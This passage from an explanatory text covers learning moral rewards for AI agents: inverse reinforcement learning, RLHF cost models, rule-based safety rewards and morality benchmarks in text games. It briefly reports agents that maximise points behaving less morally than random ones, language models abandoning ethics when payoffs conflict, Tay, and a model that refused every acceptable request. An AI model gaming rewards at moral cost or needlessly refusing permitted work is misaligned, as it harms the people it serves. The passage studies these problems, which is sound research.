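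These language-model methods balance rewards for things like accuracy, so they show how to stop one scale from dominating but not whether the resulting compromise is morally better. Other work uses moral theories directly. *MoralReason* (2025) trains language models on utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based frameworks, but its reward relies partly on keywords in the model's reasoning and, according to the paper, may miss moral nuance. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) asks a language model to judge behaviour by five standards, including duty and total benefit, and then to give an overall assessment, but the prompt doesn't specify how to weigh the standards against one another.

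*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trained a small model on dilemmas in which a logic program had verified that no action could satisfy every duty. The model argued each case and judged its own arguments against one another. Its decisions became more consistent, but its moral judgement didn't improve.

### Asking people for the exchange rate

Ecoffet and Lehman also consider the possibility that a common scale exists but is hard to find. A designer could ask people what an agent should do when it is unsure which theory is right, and work out the scale from their answers.

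Suppose someone with equal credence in both theories would divert the trolley in the three-option case when ten people are on the track, but would do nothing when there are five. Given the table, the deontological values must then be multiplied by a factor between 3 and 8. Asking the person further questions would narrow the range.

But someone with only 20 per cent credence in deontology would give the same answers if the multiplier were between 12 and 32. From the answers, we can infer only the product of a person's credence in a theory and how much they think is at stake if it is true. An agent trained on the answers would behave the same way with either combination of credence and multiplier, until somebody changed its credences.

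## Can the reward be learned from human examples?

A designer can watch what people do instead of asking them how much is at stake. Most people know how to drive near a school, but few could say how many points a driver should lose for speeding past one. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to work out the points from the behaviour. It looks for a reward function that would explain examples of a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for the best policy.

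### Working backwards from behaviour

The designer records what people do, assumes some rule for how their choices depend on their rewards, and then solves for the rewards. Suppose a human pilot flies the medicine drone by remote control, and the designer thinks that only delay and flights over the playground matter. The unknown reward for a trip is

$$R = -w_d \times \text{minutes of delay} - w_p \times \text{flights over the playground}$$

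The simplest assumption is that the pilot always picks the best route. If the pilot goes around the playground when the detour takes two minutes but flies over it when the detour takes five, $w_p$ must lie between $2w_d$ and $5w_d$. If each minute of delay is worth 10 points, the playground penalty is between 20 and 50 points.

The upper limit on the penalty comes only from the day the pilot flew over the children. If the pilot had always flown round them, we would know only that the penalty is at least as large as the longest detour. So the more consistently people follow a rule, the less we can learn from their behaviour about how much it matters to them.

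Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy $\pi$ optimal. A candidate reward passes if, in every state, the action people chose is worth at least as much as any other:

$$Q_R(s, \pi(s)) \geq Q_R(s, a) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a$$

A reward of zero for everything makes any behavior optimal, because every action is then worth zero. The algorithm therefore needs another criterion for choosing among candidate rewards. People also make mistakes, and a few mistakes can mean that no sensible reward makes everything they did optimal.

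Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, addressed both problems by assuming that people usually, but not always, choose well. When actions have predictable results, the probability that someone takes a route $\zeta$ is

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z}$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the total reward along the route and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all possible routes. Better routes are exponentially more likely. A route worth one more point than another is about 2.7 times as likely, and a route worth two more points is about 7.4 times as likely.

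The algorithm starts with trial weights, calculates how often people with those weights would do each thing, and compares the results with the records. If the trial weights predict playground flights on 20 per cent of trips and real pilots make them on 5 per cent, the algorithm raises the penalty for them. It stops when the predicted averages match the recorded ones. Many probability distributions would match them, and "maximum entropy" means choosing the one that adds no preferences between routes beyond those needed to match the averages.

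Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS tracks covered more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of each type of road and the number of hard left turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most probable route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72 per cent for a model that always predicted the fastest route. The learned weights can be converted into seconds, so they show how much extra time a driver would accept to avoid a turn. These exchange rates come from the drivers' choices, so nobody had to guess them, but the people who live along the route might want different ones.

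The 2008 method handles chance only approximately, so it can underweight rare harms. Suppose the drone's shortcut gains 2 points but hits a cyclist one time in a hundred. The method multiplies each outcome's probability by $e^R$ and adds the results, so an accident with an enormous penalty contributes almost nothing, while each of the 99 harmless crossings keeps its full weight of $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Even with an infinite penalty, the formula predicts that people will take the shortcut about 88 per cent of the time. If careful people take it 1 per cent of the time, no penalty for accidents can make the formula match their behaviour.

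A later version, *maximum causal entropy* IRL, bases each choice on its expected return, so a larger penalty for accidents does make the shortcut less likely. In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) called it the most popular form of IRL at the time.

### How large a penalty does behaviour reveal?

Suppose that breaking a rule gains $g$ points and loses $c$, while keeping it earns nothing. Applied to this single choice, the exponential rule gives

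$$P(\text{break}) = \frac{e^{\beta(g-c)}}{1 + e^{\beta(g-c)}}$$

The number $\beta$ is the person's assumed level of *rationality*. At $\beta = 0$ the person tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows the person picks the better option more and more reliably. Dividing by the probability of keeping the rule and taking logarithms gives the penalty:

$$c = g + \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{1 - P}{P}$$

If someone breaks the rule once in 100 chances to gain 2 points, the log-odds of keeping it are $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$. The penalty is then $2 + 4.6 = 6.6$ with $\beta = 1$ and $2 + 9.2 = 11.2$ with $\beta = 0.5$.

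| How often the person breaks the rule to gain 2 | Penalty if β = 1 | Penalty if β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Once in 10 | 4.2 | 6.4 |
| Once in 100 | 6.6 | 11.2 |
| Once in 10,000 | 11.2 | 20.4 |
| Never | No upper limit | No upper limit |

The bottom row causes a problem in training. If the records contain no violations, a model with any finite penalty still predicts a few, so the algorithm keeps raising the penalty. It stops only when the designer ends the training or adds a term that keeps the weights small, and in both cases the designer sets the penalty unintentionally.

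Two agents trained with penalties of 6.6 and 11.2 would both keep the rule when breaking it gains 2 points, and in that respect they would behave better than the person they learned from. But if breaking the rule gained 8 points, only the agent with the smaller penalty would break it, and it would do so every time.

A designer can estimate $\beta$ by watching the same person face temptations of different sizes. Suppose the person breaks the rule once in 100 chances to gain 2, and once in 10 chances to gain 4. The formula gives $\beta(c - 2) = 4.6$ and $\beta(c - 4) = 2.2$, so $\beta = 1.2$ and $c = 5.8$. This estimate assumes that the person is equally rational in both cases. Someone with a penalty of 6.6 whose $\beta$ falls from 1 to 0.85 when the temptation doubles would break the rule at the same rates.

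The assumed rule can also produce a penalty where there isn't one. Ziebart and colleagues compare their model, which assigns probabilities to whole routes, with an older one that assigns them to each action in turn. Suppose a pilot who doesn't care about playgrounds has three equally good routes, one over the playground and two around it, and uses each a third of the time. The route model correctly gives all three the same reward. In the action model, the pilot first chooses between flying over and going round. The pilot goes round twice as often, so the model gives the playground route a reward that is lower by $\ln 2$, or about 0.7 points.

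### Values or mistakes?

The choice of $\beta$ is one case of a more general problem. Suppose a pilot flies over the playground on every trip. The pilot may value speed and be good at choosing fast routes, may hate flying over children but be so bad at choosing that they always take the route they like least, or may have no preference and fly by habit. All three explanations fit the trips perfectly, and we couldn't distinguish between them by observing a thousand more.

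The data don't rule out the second explanation, though nobody would take it seriously. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because absurd combinations of values and irrationality can be as simple as sensible ones. The designer therefore has to add an assumption about how people go wrong.

Less absurd cases are common. Suppose a driver half the time takes a risky shortcut that gains 2 points but carries a 1 per cent risk of hitting a cyclist. Someone who chooses each option half the time must think them equally good, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty for hitting a cyclist is $2/0.01 = 200$. But if the driver believes the risk is one in a thousand, the penalty is 2,000. Drivers who care little about cyclists and drivers who care a great deal but underestimate the danger leave the same records. An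 agent that learned a penalty of 200 from the second kind of driver would build their mistake about the risk into its reward function.

A wrong discount factor has a similar effect. If the harm comes 20 steps later, the penalty inferred from the same half-and-half driver is 558 with a discount factor of 0.95 and about 245 with 0.99.

Misjudging $\beta$ is harmless if the algorithm learns every part of the reward from behaviour, because the error multiplies all the rewards by the same factor and doesn't change the best policy. Skalse and Abate prove general results of this kind in a 2023 paper on misspecification in IRL, and show that a wrong discount factor, unlike a wrong $\beta$, is generally harmful. But designers of moral agents often write the task reward themselves and learn only the moral part. They hope to learn the size of the moral reward relative to the task reward instead of guessing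 it, and a misjudged $\beta$ changes that relative size.

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, combine a task reward and a learned reward in this way. The task is the Pac-Man game from earlier, in which the agent should leave the ghosts alone even though eating them earns points. The agent has to learn this requirement from 100 examples of play rather than receiving it as a rule.

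The examples come from a program, not from people. The team trained it on the game's own rewards plus a penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, and made it act at random 3 per cent of the time to imitate human error. The experiment is a useful test because we know the reward that produced the behaviour and can compare it with the one that IRL recovers.

As a check, the team also ran IRL on ordinary play, without the ghost penalty. The table below shows the published weights, rescaled so that a dot is always worth 10 points.

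| Event | Game's reward | Learned from ordinary play | Reward behind the ghost-avoiding play | Learned from ghost-avoiding play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Winning | 500 | 569 | 500 | 194 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | 1,158 | −800 | −3,418 |
| Losing | −500 | −3,890 | −500 | −825 |

IRL got the sign of every weight right, but in both cases it got the sizes badly wrong. The weights it learned from ordinary play overstated the value of a ghost almost sixfold and the penalty for losing almost eightfold. Noothigattu and colleagues call these weights almost equivalent to the true ones because they lead to much the same play. That is true in this maze, where a player who wants to survive plays much the same way whether death loses 500 points or 3,890.

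The algorithm inferred from the ghost-avoiding play that eating a ghost is about four times as bad as losing the game. The reward that produced the examples made it only 1.6 times as bad. Under either reward, an agent would die rather than eat a ghost to survive, but it would be much more cautious about a small risk of eating one with the learned weights.

The team also gave the algorithm a lot of help by limiting the reward to the four things that mattered: dots eaten, ghosts eaten, winning and losing. On a street, someone would have to decide which features could matter morally before the algorithm could learn their weights.

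To combine the learned reward with the game's own, the team scaled the learned weights to roughly the same total size as the game's rewards, which made the ghost penalty about 930. They then trained two policies. The one trained on the game's reward scored 1,676 on average, while the one trained on the learned reward scored 1,269 and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game. An orchestrator chooses which policy to follow at each step. It learns from a mixture of the two rewards, with a weight of $\lambda$ on the learned one and $1 - \lambda$ on the game's.

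When $\lambda$ was at most 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and when it was above 0.22 it ate almost none. This roughly matches the break-even rule. Counting only immediate rewards, eating a ghost stops being worthwhile when $930\lambda = 200(1 - \lambda)$, which gives $\lambda \approx 0.18$. If the team had scaled the learned weights to half the size, the same calculation would have given about 0.30. So the agent learned from the examples that eating ghosts is bad, but whether the penalty was large enough to stop it depended on the scaling and $\lambda$, both of which the designers chose.

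For moderate values of $\lambda$, the orchestrator sensibly followed the points-maximising policy while the ghosts were dangerous and switched to the ghost-avoiding policy whenever a power pellet made them edible. An observer can see which policy is in use at every step. The team republished the work the following year as *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, and they suggest learning $\lambda$ from demonstrations too.

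### Babies and milk

Collecting examples of people doing the agent's job well can be expensive. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin instead use records of people doing any activity, such as jogging or shopping. They assume that most people behave ethically, so an action that hardly anyone takes is probably wrong, and one that almost everyone takes is probably right.

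Write $P_Q(a|s)$ for the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $P_H(a|s)$ for the corresponding figure from the human records. Wu and Lin add this to the task reward:

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } P_Q(a|s) > P_H(a|s) \text{ and } P_H(a|s) < \tau_n \\ +c_p D & \text{if } P_Q(a|s) < P_H(a|s) \text{ and } P_H(a|s) > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

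$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the agent's choices in that state with people's. The agent loses points for actions people almost never take and gains points for actions they almost always take. Unlike shaping with potentials, these adjustments are meant to change which policy is best.

In the main test, a robot crosses a room of 10 by 10 squares to fetch some milk. It gets 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every other step. The room contains 16 babies. Stepping on a square with a quiet baby hurts it, and stepping on a square with a crying baby comforts it, but neither affects the task reward. There are 48,620 shortest routes, so the robot has many ways to treat the babies better without taking longer. The "people" are random walkers that avoid quiet babies and comfort adjacent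 crying ones, each with a probability of 95 per cent.

With the shaping reward, the robot crossed fewer quiet babies and comforted more crying ones than without it. It also comforted more than the simulated people did, which is an advantage over copying people's actions directly. The simulated people helped only the crying babies they happened to pass, while the robot planned its route to reach them.

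The designer still has to set $c_n$, $c_p$, $\tau_n$, $\tau_p$ and a constant $C$, which says how much to trust each recorded choice. Wu and Lin set $C$ to 0.95. $P_H$ isn't simply how often people take an action. It is the estimated probability that the action is the single right one. With two possible actions, the published formula makes the odds in favour of the more popular one

$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{n-m} = 19^{\,n-m}$$

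where $n$ people took it and $m$ took the other. If 51 people go round a puddle and 49 walk through it, the odds that walking through is wrong are $19^2 = 361$ to 1. With $C = 0.6$, the same records would give odds of 2.25 to 1.

The size of the penalty also depends on how much data the designer has. If six people go round a quiet baby and four step over it, and the robot is equally likely to do either, $D$ is about 2.25. If the designer records a hundred people with the same 60–40 split, $D$ rises to about 29, although the baby is no worse off. With ten people, stepping over the baby loses $2.25c_n$ and going round gains $2.25c_p$. By the break-even rule, $c_n + c_p$ must exceed about 0.89 for the shaping to outweigh a saving of 2 points.

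Wu and Lin report results for the values of $c_n$ and $c_p$ that performed best, which they could identify in this room by counting babies. But a designer who can count the wrongs could also penalise them directly. The method would be most useful where nobody has listed the wrongs, and there the designer would have no such count to use in choosing the values.

$D$ also doesn't measure how serious an act is. Hardly anyone walks backwards to the shops, so a robot that did so would lose points in the same way as one that stepped on babies. Another problem appears in Wu and Lin's driving test, where the simulated people put avoiding wounded cats ahead of avoiding collisions with other cars, a ranking that few real drivers would accept. The agent learned to spare the cats without a significant increase in collisions, partly because its task reward already deducted 20 points for a crash.

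### Learning several values at once

Examples of good conduct rarely show how bad the alternatives are. A pilot who always reports the arrival time honestly shows that honesty is better than silence or lying, but not whether silence or lying is worse. An agent that can't always be honest, perhaps because its clock is faulty, needs that ranking to choose between the two.

One remedy is to ask people to compare examples. In *MORAL*, Peschl and colleagues (2022) first learn the norms from demonstrations, with a separate reward function for each expert. They then show a person pairs of the agent's attempts and ask which is better. To settle conflicts between the norms, they use the answers to decide how much weight each reward should get.

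Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning*, reverse the order. They first use comparisons to learn what each value means, then use demonstrations to learn how heavily a particular person weighs each one. They call these weights the person's *value system*.

For each value, experts compare two routes and give a number $y$ between 0 and 1 for how much better the first one does. The algorithm looks for scores $A$ that satisfy

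$$y = \frac{e^{A(\text{first})}}{e^{A(\text{first})} + e^{A(\text{second})}}$$

Because the experts say how much better one route is, their comparisons determine the size of the gap as well as its direction. An answer of 0.73 means a gap of one point, and 0.99 means a gap of 4.6. But near the ends of the range, a small change in the answer changes the gap a lot. An expert who says 0.999 instead of 0.99 raises the gap to 6.9, and few people could say which of the two they meant.

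Where experts can't give such precise numbers, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest letting them rate each route and putting the ratings into the same formula. The best and worst routes then end up 4 points apart on a scale from 1 to 5, but 9 points apart on a scale from 1 to 10. This difference is harmless if every value uses the same scale and the agent has no other reward. But if safety and comfort share a scale, the most dangerous route and the bumpiest route can lose the same number of points, and the weights have to correct for this.

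The weight on each value is learned through maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning. In a simulated high-rise fire, the two values were professionalism and proximity. Proximity here means saving people even at great risk to the firefighter. The algorithm recovered the weights of six simulated firefighters to within about 0.002.

It did less well on a 714-segment road network based on Shanghai's, where the values were sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The table shows four of the ten simulated drivers, with their weights in that order.

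| True weights | Learned weights | Correct on random pairs of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.34, 0.35, 0.31 | 98.3% |

The driver in the second row cares nothing about sustainability, but the algorithm gave it 15 per cent of the weight. The algorithm could not have detected this error, because fast routes on these roads also tend to use less fuel, and the driver takes the same routes with either set of weights, apart from ties.

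The difference would show on roads where the faster route uses more fuel. Suppose a new route saves one unit of time and uses four more units of fuel. With the true weights, the total rises by 0.67, so the driver takes it. With the learned weights, the total changes by $0.45 - 4 \times 0.15 = -0.15$, so an agent acting for the driver refuses. Here the mistake happens to help the environment. The third driver's learned weights err the other way, giving some importance to speed, which the driver doesn't care about.

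These conditions were favourable because the simulated agents always acted on their values, everyone shared one understanding of what each value meant, and the algorithm was given the choice probabilities from each agent's actual policy rather than a limited sample of trips. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would carry over to real data. They also assume that a value system is a weighted sum, which leaves out anyone who gives safety strict priority over comfort.

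### What examples leave out

Arnold and colleagues argue that IRL can't teach morality by itself. Their most familiar objection is that an agent that learns from bad conduct will behave badly. Their ShopWorld agents, for example, would shoplift if they imitated shoplifters. Arnold and colleagues also cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people on Twitter in 2016 and soon sounded like a Nazi.

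Wu and Lin reply that their method doesn't need examples of the task. A designer can gather records of people with many different goals, so shoplifters would be a small minority of the people walking past shelves. This reply works well for wrongs that few people commit, or that only one kind of job makes tempting, but it fails for wrongs that most people commit. If nearly everyone drives slightly above the speed limit, their formula deducts points from a car that stays within the limit, because the car is doing what people almost never do.

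Another objection is that an agent that learns by watching people sees only the situations they get into, and people avoid some situations because they are forbidden. No designer can let a robot learn by trial and error that it mustn't stab anyone, and nobody will demonstrate a stabbing. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the agent may never learn what to do in such situations, where norms are most useful.

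Maximum entropy IRL learns from options that people pass up. If a thousand people have a knife in their hand and a stranger beside them, and none of them stabs the stranger, the algorithm will infer a penalty for stabbing, provided the designer has included stabbing among the things that can matter. It can't infer how large the penalty is, and it learns nothing about how to behave after a violation, such as whether a robot that has injured someone should stop, call for help or carry on. In Wu and Lin's method, every action has the same $P_H$ in a state with no human records, so with sensible thresholds the moral reward there is zero.

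Arnold and colleagues also object that the agent might learn what to do without learning why. One carer responds to a patient in pain by calling a nurse, and another by rushing over to hold the patient's hand. Both follow the norm of attending to people in pain, but an algorithm that looks only at behaviour may treat them as conflicting examples. It also can't tell the patient why it chose one action over the other, or revise its view when someone points out a mistake.

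The recent methods address some of this. Someone can read a weight of 0.54 on sustainability and dispute or change it, and the Pac-Man orchestrator shows which policy it is following. But we can learn from a weight only how much something counts, not why it should. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that when a person serves us a vegan lunch, we may accept their belief that it was right as a sufficient explanation, but we would be slower to accept that explanation from a machine.

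Wu and Lin try to answer the objection about norms that depend on the past, such as those that send the hospital robot in opposite directions along the same corridor. They propose storing recent human choices for each state in a queue, so that old records drop out and a norm's penalties disappear once people stop following it. The queue handles norms that change over the years, which is a different problem. In the corridor, half the recorded people would turn towards the ward and half towards the pharmacy, so $P_H$ would be one half for each direction and the robot would get no moral reward for either.

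Arnold and colleagues would rather have the agent store its norms as explicit rules in a formal language, and maximise its reward only among the actions that satisfy those rules as far as possible. People could tell the agent some rules, and it could still learn others by watching people, using algorithms that infer rules instead of rewards from examples. A rule such as "pay before you leave" needs no penalty of 6.6 or 11.2, and the agent can cite it as a reason. But an algorithm given only examples of shoplifting wouldn't infer that rule either.

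## Do moral rewards work for language models?

People can give a language model a rule such as "pay before you leave" in one sentence, and the model can usually explain the reason for it. Whether it follows the rule depends largely on its training, much of which uses rewards. In this training, the state is the text so far, the action is the model's answer, and the reward is a score for that answer. These scores can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but the number of points a wrong answer loses often has little to do with how wrong it is.

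### From comparisons to scores

Few people could say whether an answer deserves 6 points or 7, so in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers ask labellers which of two answers to the same question is better. Sometimes another language model chooses instead. Developers then train a *reward model*, a network that gives each answer a score, to predict these choices. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score highly.

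Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, use the Bradley–Terry formula, which has the same form as the one that turned experts' comparisons of routes into scores. If two answers have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Only the gap between the two scores matters. If nine in ten labellers prefer A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Labellers don't say how much better A is, so for a single pair the size of the gap depends only on the share who prefer A.

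If the raters all prefer the same response, the gap between the two responses' rewards has no upper limit, just like the penalty inferred from people who never break a rule. The training loss, $-\ln P$, is 0.31 with a gap of 1 and 0.007 with a gap of 5, and it keeps falling as the gap widens.

Suppose every labeller prefers a letter without a spelling mistake to the same letter with one, and nine in ten prefer an answer that refuses to help a man read his wife's messages to one that helps him. The formula sets the reward gap between the two answers at 2.2 but puts no upper limit on the gap between the two letters, so the reward model could easily learn that a spelling mistake is worse than helping a man spy on his wife.

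In practice, the gap stops growing for the same reasons as in inverse reinforcement learning, and also because the network uses the same weights to score every answer. If developers add half the square of the gap to the loss, ten unanimous labellers produce a gap of about 1.6 and a hundred produce a gap of about 3.4. The second gap is larger only because the developer asked more people, since the answer is no worse.

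The effect of a gap also depends on the penalty that developers usually subtract when the model moves away from the original. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes this penalty as $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. The best policy under this penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the original model was equally likely to refuse the husband or to help him. With a gap of 2.2 and $\beta = 1$, the trained model helps him one time in ten, which matches the share of labellers who preferred that answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, it helps him about once in 3.5 billion times. Adjusting $\beta$ to keep the model's writing fluent therefore also changes how often the model does wrong.

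### A separate limit on harm

Labellers who compare two responses with a single judgement have to weigh harm against helpfulness themselves, without saying how they did it. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a model might give a full answer, which is more helpful, or refuse, which is less harmful.

Dai and colleagues had labellers rank answers separately for helpfulness and safety. Labellers agreed 69 per cent of the time on helpfulness and 67 per cent on safety, compared with 62 per cent when they gave a single overall preference. The team trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the safety rankings. Labellers also marked each answer as safe or unsafe, and training pushed the cost of unsafe answers above zero and the cost of safe ones below it. Zero on the cost scale therefore marks the boundary between safe and unsafe answers, which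 comparisons alone can't establish.

Dai and colleagues aimed to maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. This was too hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead, using the Lagrangian method described earlier to adjust the penalty. Under this limit, safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, one harmful answer with a cost of 9 and nine safe answers with a cost of −1 average zero. Because the cost model is trained on comparisons and labels, training can also keep lowering the cost of an answer that everyone agrees is safe. Adding harmless cooking questions to the training set could therefore allow more harmful answers elsewhere.

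The method still worked well. Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test questions fell from 53.08 per cent to 2.45 per cent, and human judges also found the model more helpful. Some of the improvement probably came from new questions that researchers wrote between rounds to expose the model's faults. Dai and colleagues also compared one round of their method with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of the adjustable penalty, as judged by GPT-4. They did not test any weight between 2 and 5.

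Later methods change how the limit works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit, and looks for models that meet it with high probability. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text.

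### Scores for written rules

Labellers don't always apply the standard developers intend. Some at OpenAI preferred answers about self-harm that gave the number of a US suicide hotline, which would be no use to someone in another country. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes this case and proposes writing the standard down. Constitutional AI, an earlier method, also used written principles, but some were as broad as "choose the response that is less harmful", which left the definition of harm to a model.

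Mu and colleagues break the standard into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". A grading model reads each answer and gives the probability that each statement is true. The total reward for an answer $c$ to a prompt $p$ is

$$R_{tot}(p,c) = R_{rm}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

$R_{rm}$ is the score from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each $\phi_i$ is one of the grader's probabilities, or a combination of several, and $w_i$ is its weight.

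The developers don't choose the weights directly. They rank answers in tiers. For a request the model should refuse, a brief and polite refusal is ideal, a preachy one is worse, and an answer that provides the forbidden content is worst. A program then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{tot}(\text{worse}) - R_{tot}(\text{better})\big)$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1 point.

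This is the break-even rule again. If the helpfulness model scores instructions for a bomb 3 points above a polite refusal, the rules must favour the refusal by at least 4 to put it 1 point ahead. Unlike the Bradley–Terry loss, this loss stops rewarding a wider gap once the gap reaches 1, so unanimity no longer matters. But the margin is the same for every pair of tiers. A preachy refusal must score at least 1 point below the ideal response, and bomb instructions at least 1 point below a preachy refusal, so bomb instructions must score at least 2 points below the ideal. Splitting bad refusals into two tiers would raise that minimum to 3, even though the bomb would be no more dangerous.

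The grader's probability that an answer breaks a rule doesn't measure how serious the breach is. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) describes asking a language model to score answers against rules on a scale from 0 to 1. The model mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1, so the researchers instead asked it whether the answer followed the rule and used the probability that it would say "yes". But a grader may be 99 per cent sure that an answer is slightly rude and only 60 per cent sure that it would help a poisoner, even though helping a poisoner is far more serious.

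Mu and colleagues compared three large models, using researchers on their own team as judges:

| Training | Answers without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Written rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The paper ranks the models by F1 score, which treats the percentages of unsafe answers and needless refusals as equally important, and so concludes that the rules did best. The model trained on human labels produced no unsafe answers. Someone who thinks a percentage point of unsafe answers is more than about 4.5 times as bad as a percentage point of needless refusals should prefer it. An earlier model trained on the human data had refused every acceptable request in the test, because the data contained too few examples of refusals that scored badly.

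The rules are much easier to change. Researchers labelled only 518 answers to tune the grader's instructions, and a laptop can fit the weights in a few minutes. The method needs a capable grader, since accuracy on the simple statements rose from 44 per cent with the smallest model to 94 per cent with the largest. It also needs someone to write the rules. Mu and colleagues assume that "relevant stakeholders" have already deliberated and agreed on what the model should refuse and how, and leave that process outside the scope of their work.

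### Moral penalties in text adventures

Before chatbots became common, researchers tested moral penalties on agents that played text adventures, in which the player types commands such as "open door". For *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021), Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues annotated 25 games from the 1980s. A team spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code and marking every morally relevant event. The games' own points were a poor moral guide. Even on experts' routes, 17.2 per cent of the actions that earned points were immoral, and one game deducted the same amount for torture as for ruffling leaves.

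Each immoral act received a severity of 1, 2 or 3, with murder at 3, theft at 2 and attempted theft at 1. Hendrycks and colleagues describe these degrees as ordinal, but they add them up to measure an agent's immorality. An agent that commits one theft and attempts another therefore gets the same total as an agent that commits one murder.

In the main experiments, one language model suggested commands and Q-learning chose among them. A second language model, trained on everyday moral judgements, flagged commands that seemed immoral. The researchers penalized flagged commands in two ways. One method subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each flagged command. The other, *policy shaping*, subtracted 10 from the command's estimated value when Q-learning chose what to do. The researchers also replaced the second model's flags with their own annotations to see how well each method worked with perfect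 moral information.

| Method | Immorality per game | Share of the game's points earned |
|---|---|---|
| No moral guidance | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Reward penalty, model's verdicts | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Policy shaping, model's verdicts | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Reward penalty, annotations | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Policy shaping, annotations | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Policy shaping with the model's verdicts reduced immorality by 39 per cent (the paper's text gives 64 per cent, but its table doesn't support that). It worked better than the reward penalty, but it also subtracted 10 points for an immoral act, while the reward penalty subtracted only 0.5. An agent will accept a penalty of 0.5 whenever an immoral act earns more than that, while 10 was large enough to effectively ban the act. A larger reward penalty might have worked just as well.

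Better moral information made the biggest difference. The second model was given only the command, such as "I take the lamp", which doesn't show whose lamp it is. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a reward has an advantage here because it can depend on the action's actual effects.

The agents lost hardly any points by behaving better, but they earned under 4 per cent of the points available, so they seldom reached the parts of the games that required immoral actions. Human experts who finished every game had an immorality score of 14.12. Sagar's *Patronus* uses five moral dimensions, including care, fairness and loyalty, to guide agents in text games, because a single score can't represent people who weigh those dimensions differently.

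In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with thousands of annotated scenes. Agents they trained to maximise points behaved less morally than agents that chose at random. They reported this for 30 games they had selected because point-maximising agents behaved badly in them, so the result shows that maximising points can conflict with behaving morally but exaggerates how common the conflict is.

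*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) had language models play two classic games from economics without any further training. The games came with stories in which the most profitable move was unethical, such as breaking a contract. The models often dropped the moral behaviour when it lowered their payoff.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, tried to train that weakness away with explicit moral rewards, which anyone can read and dispute. They used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect:

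| Model's move | Opponent's move | Model's points | Both players' points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 6 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 2 |

The model was Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. Its instructions called the moves "action1" and "action2", so that it couldn't simply recall what people have written about the game. The team compared four rewards:

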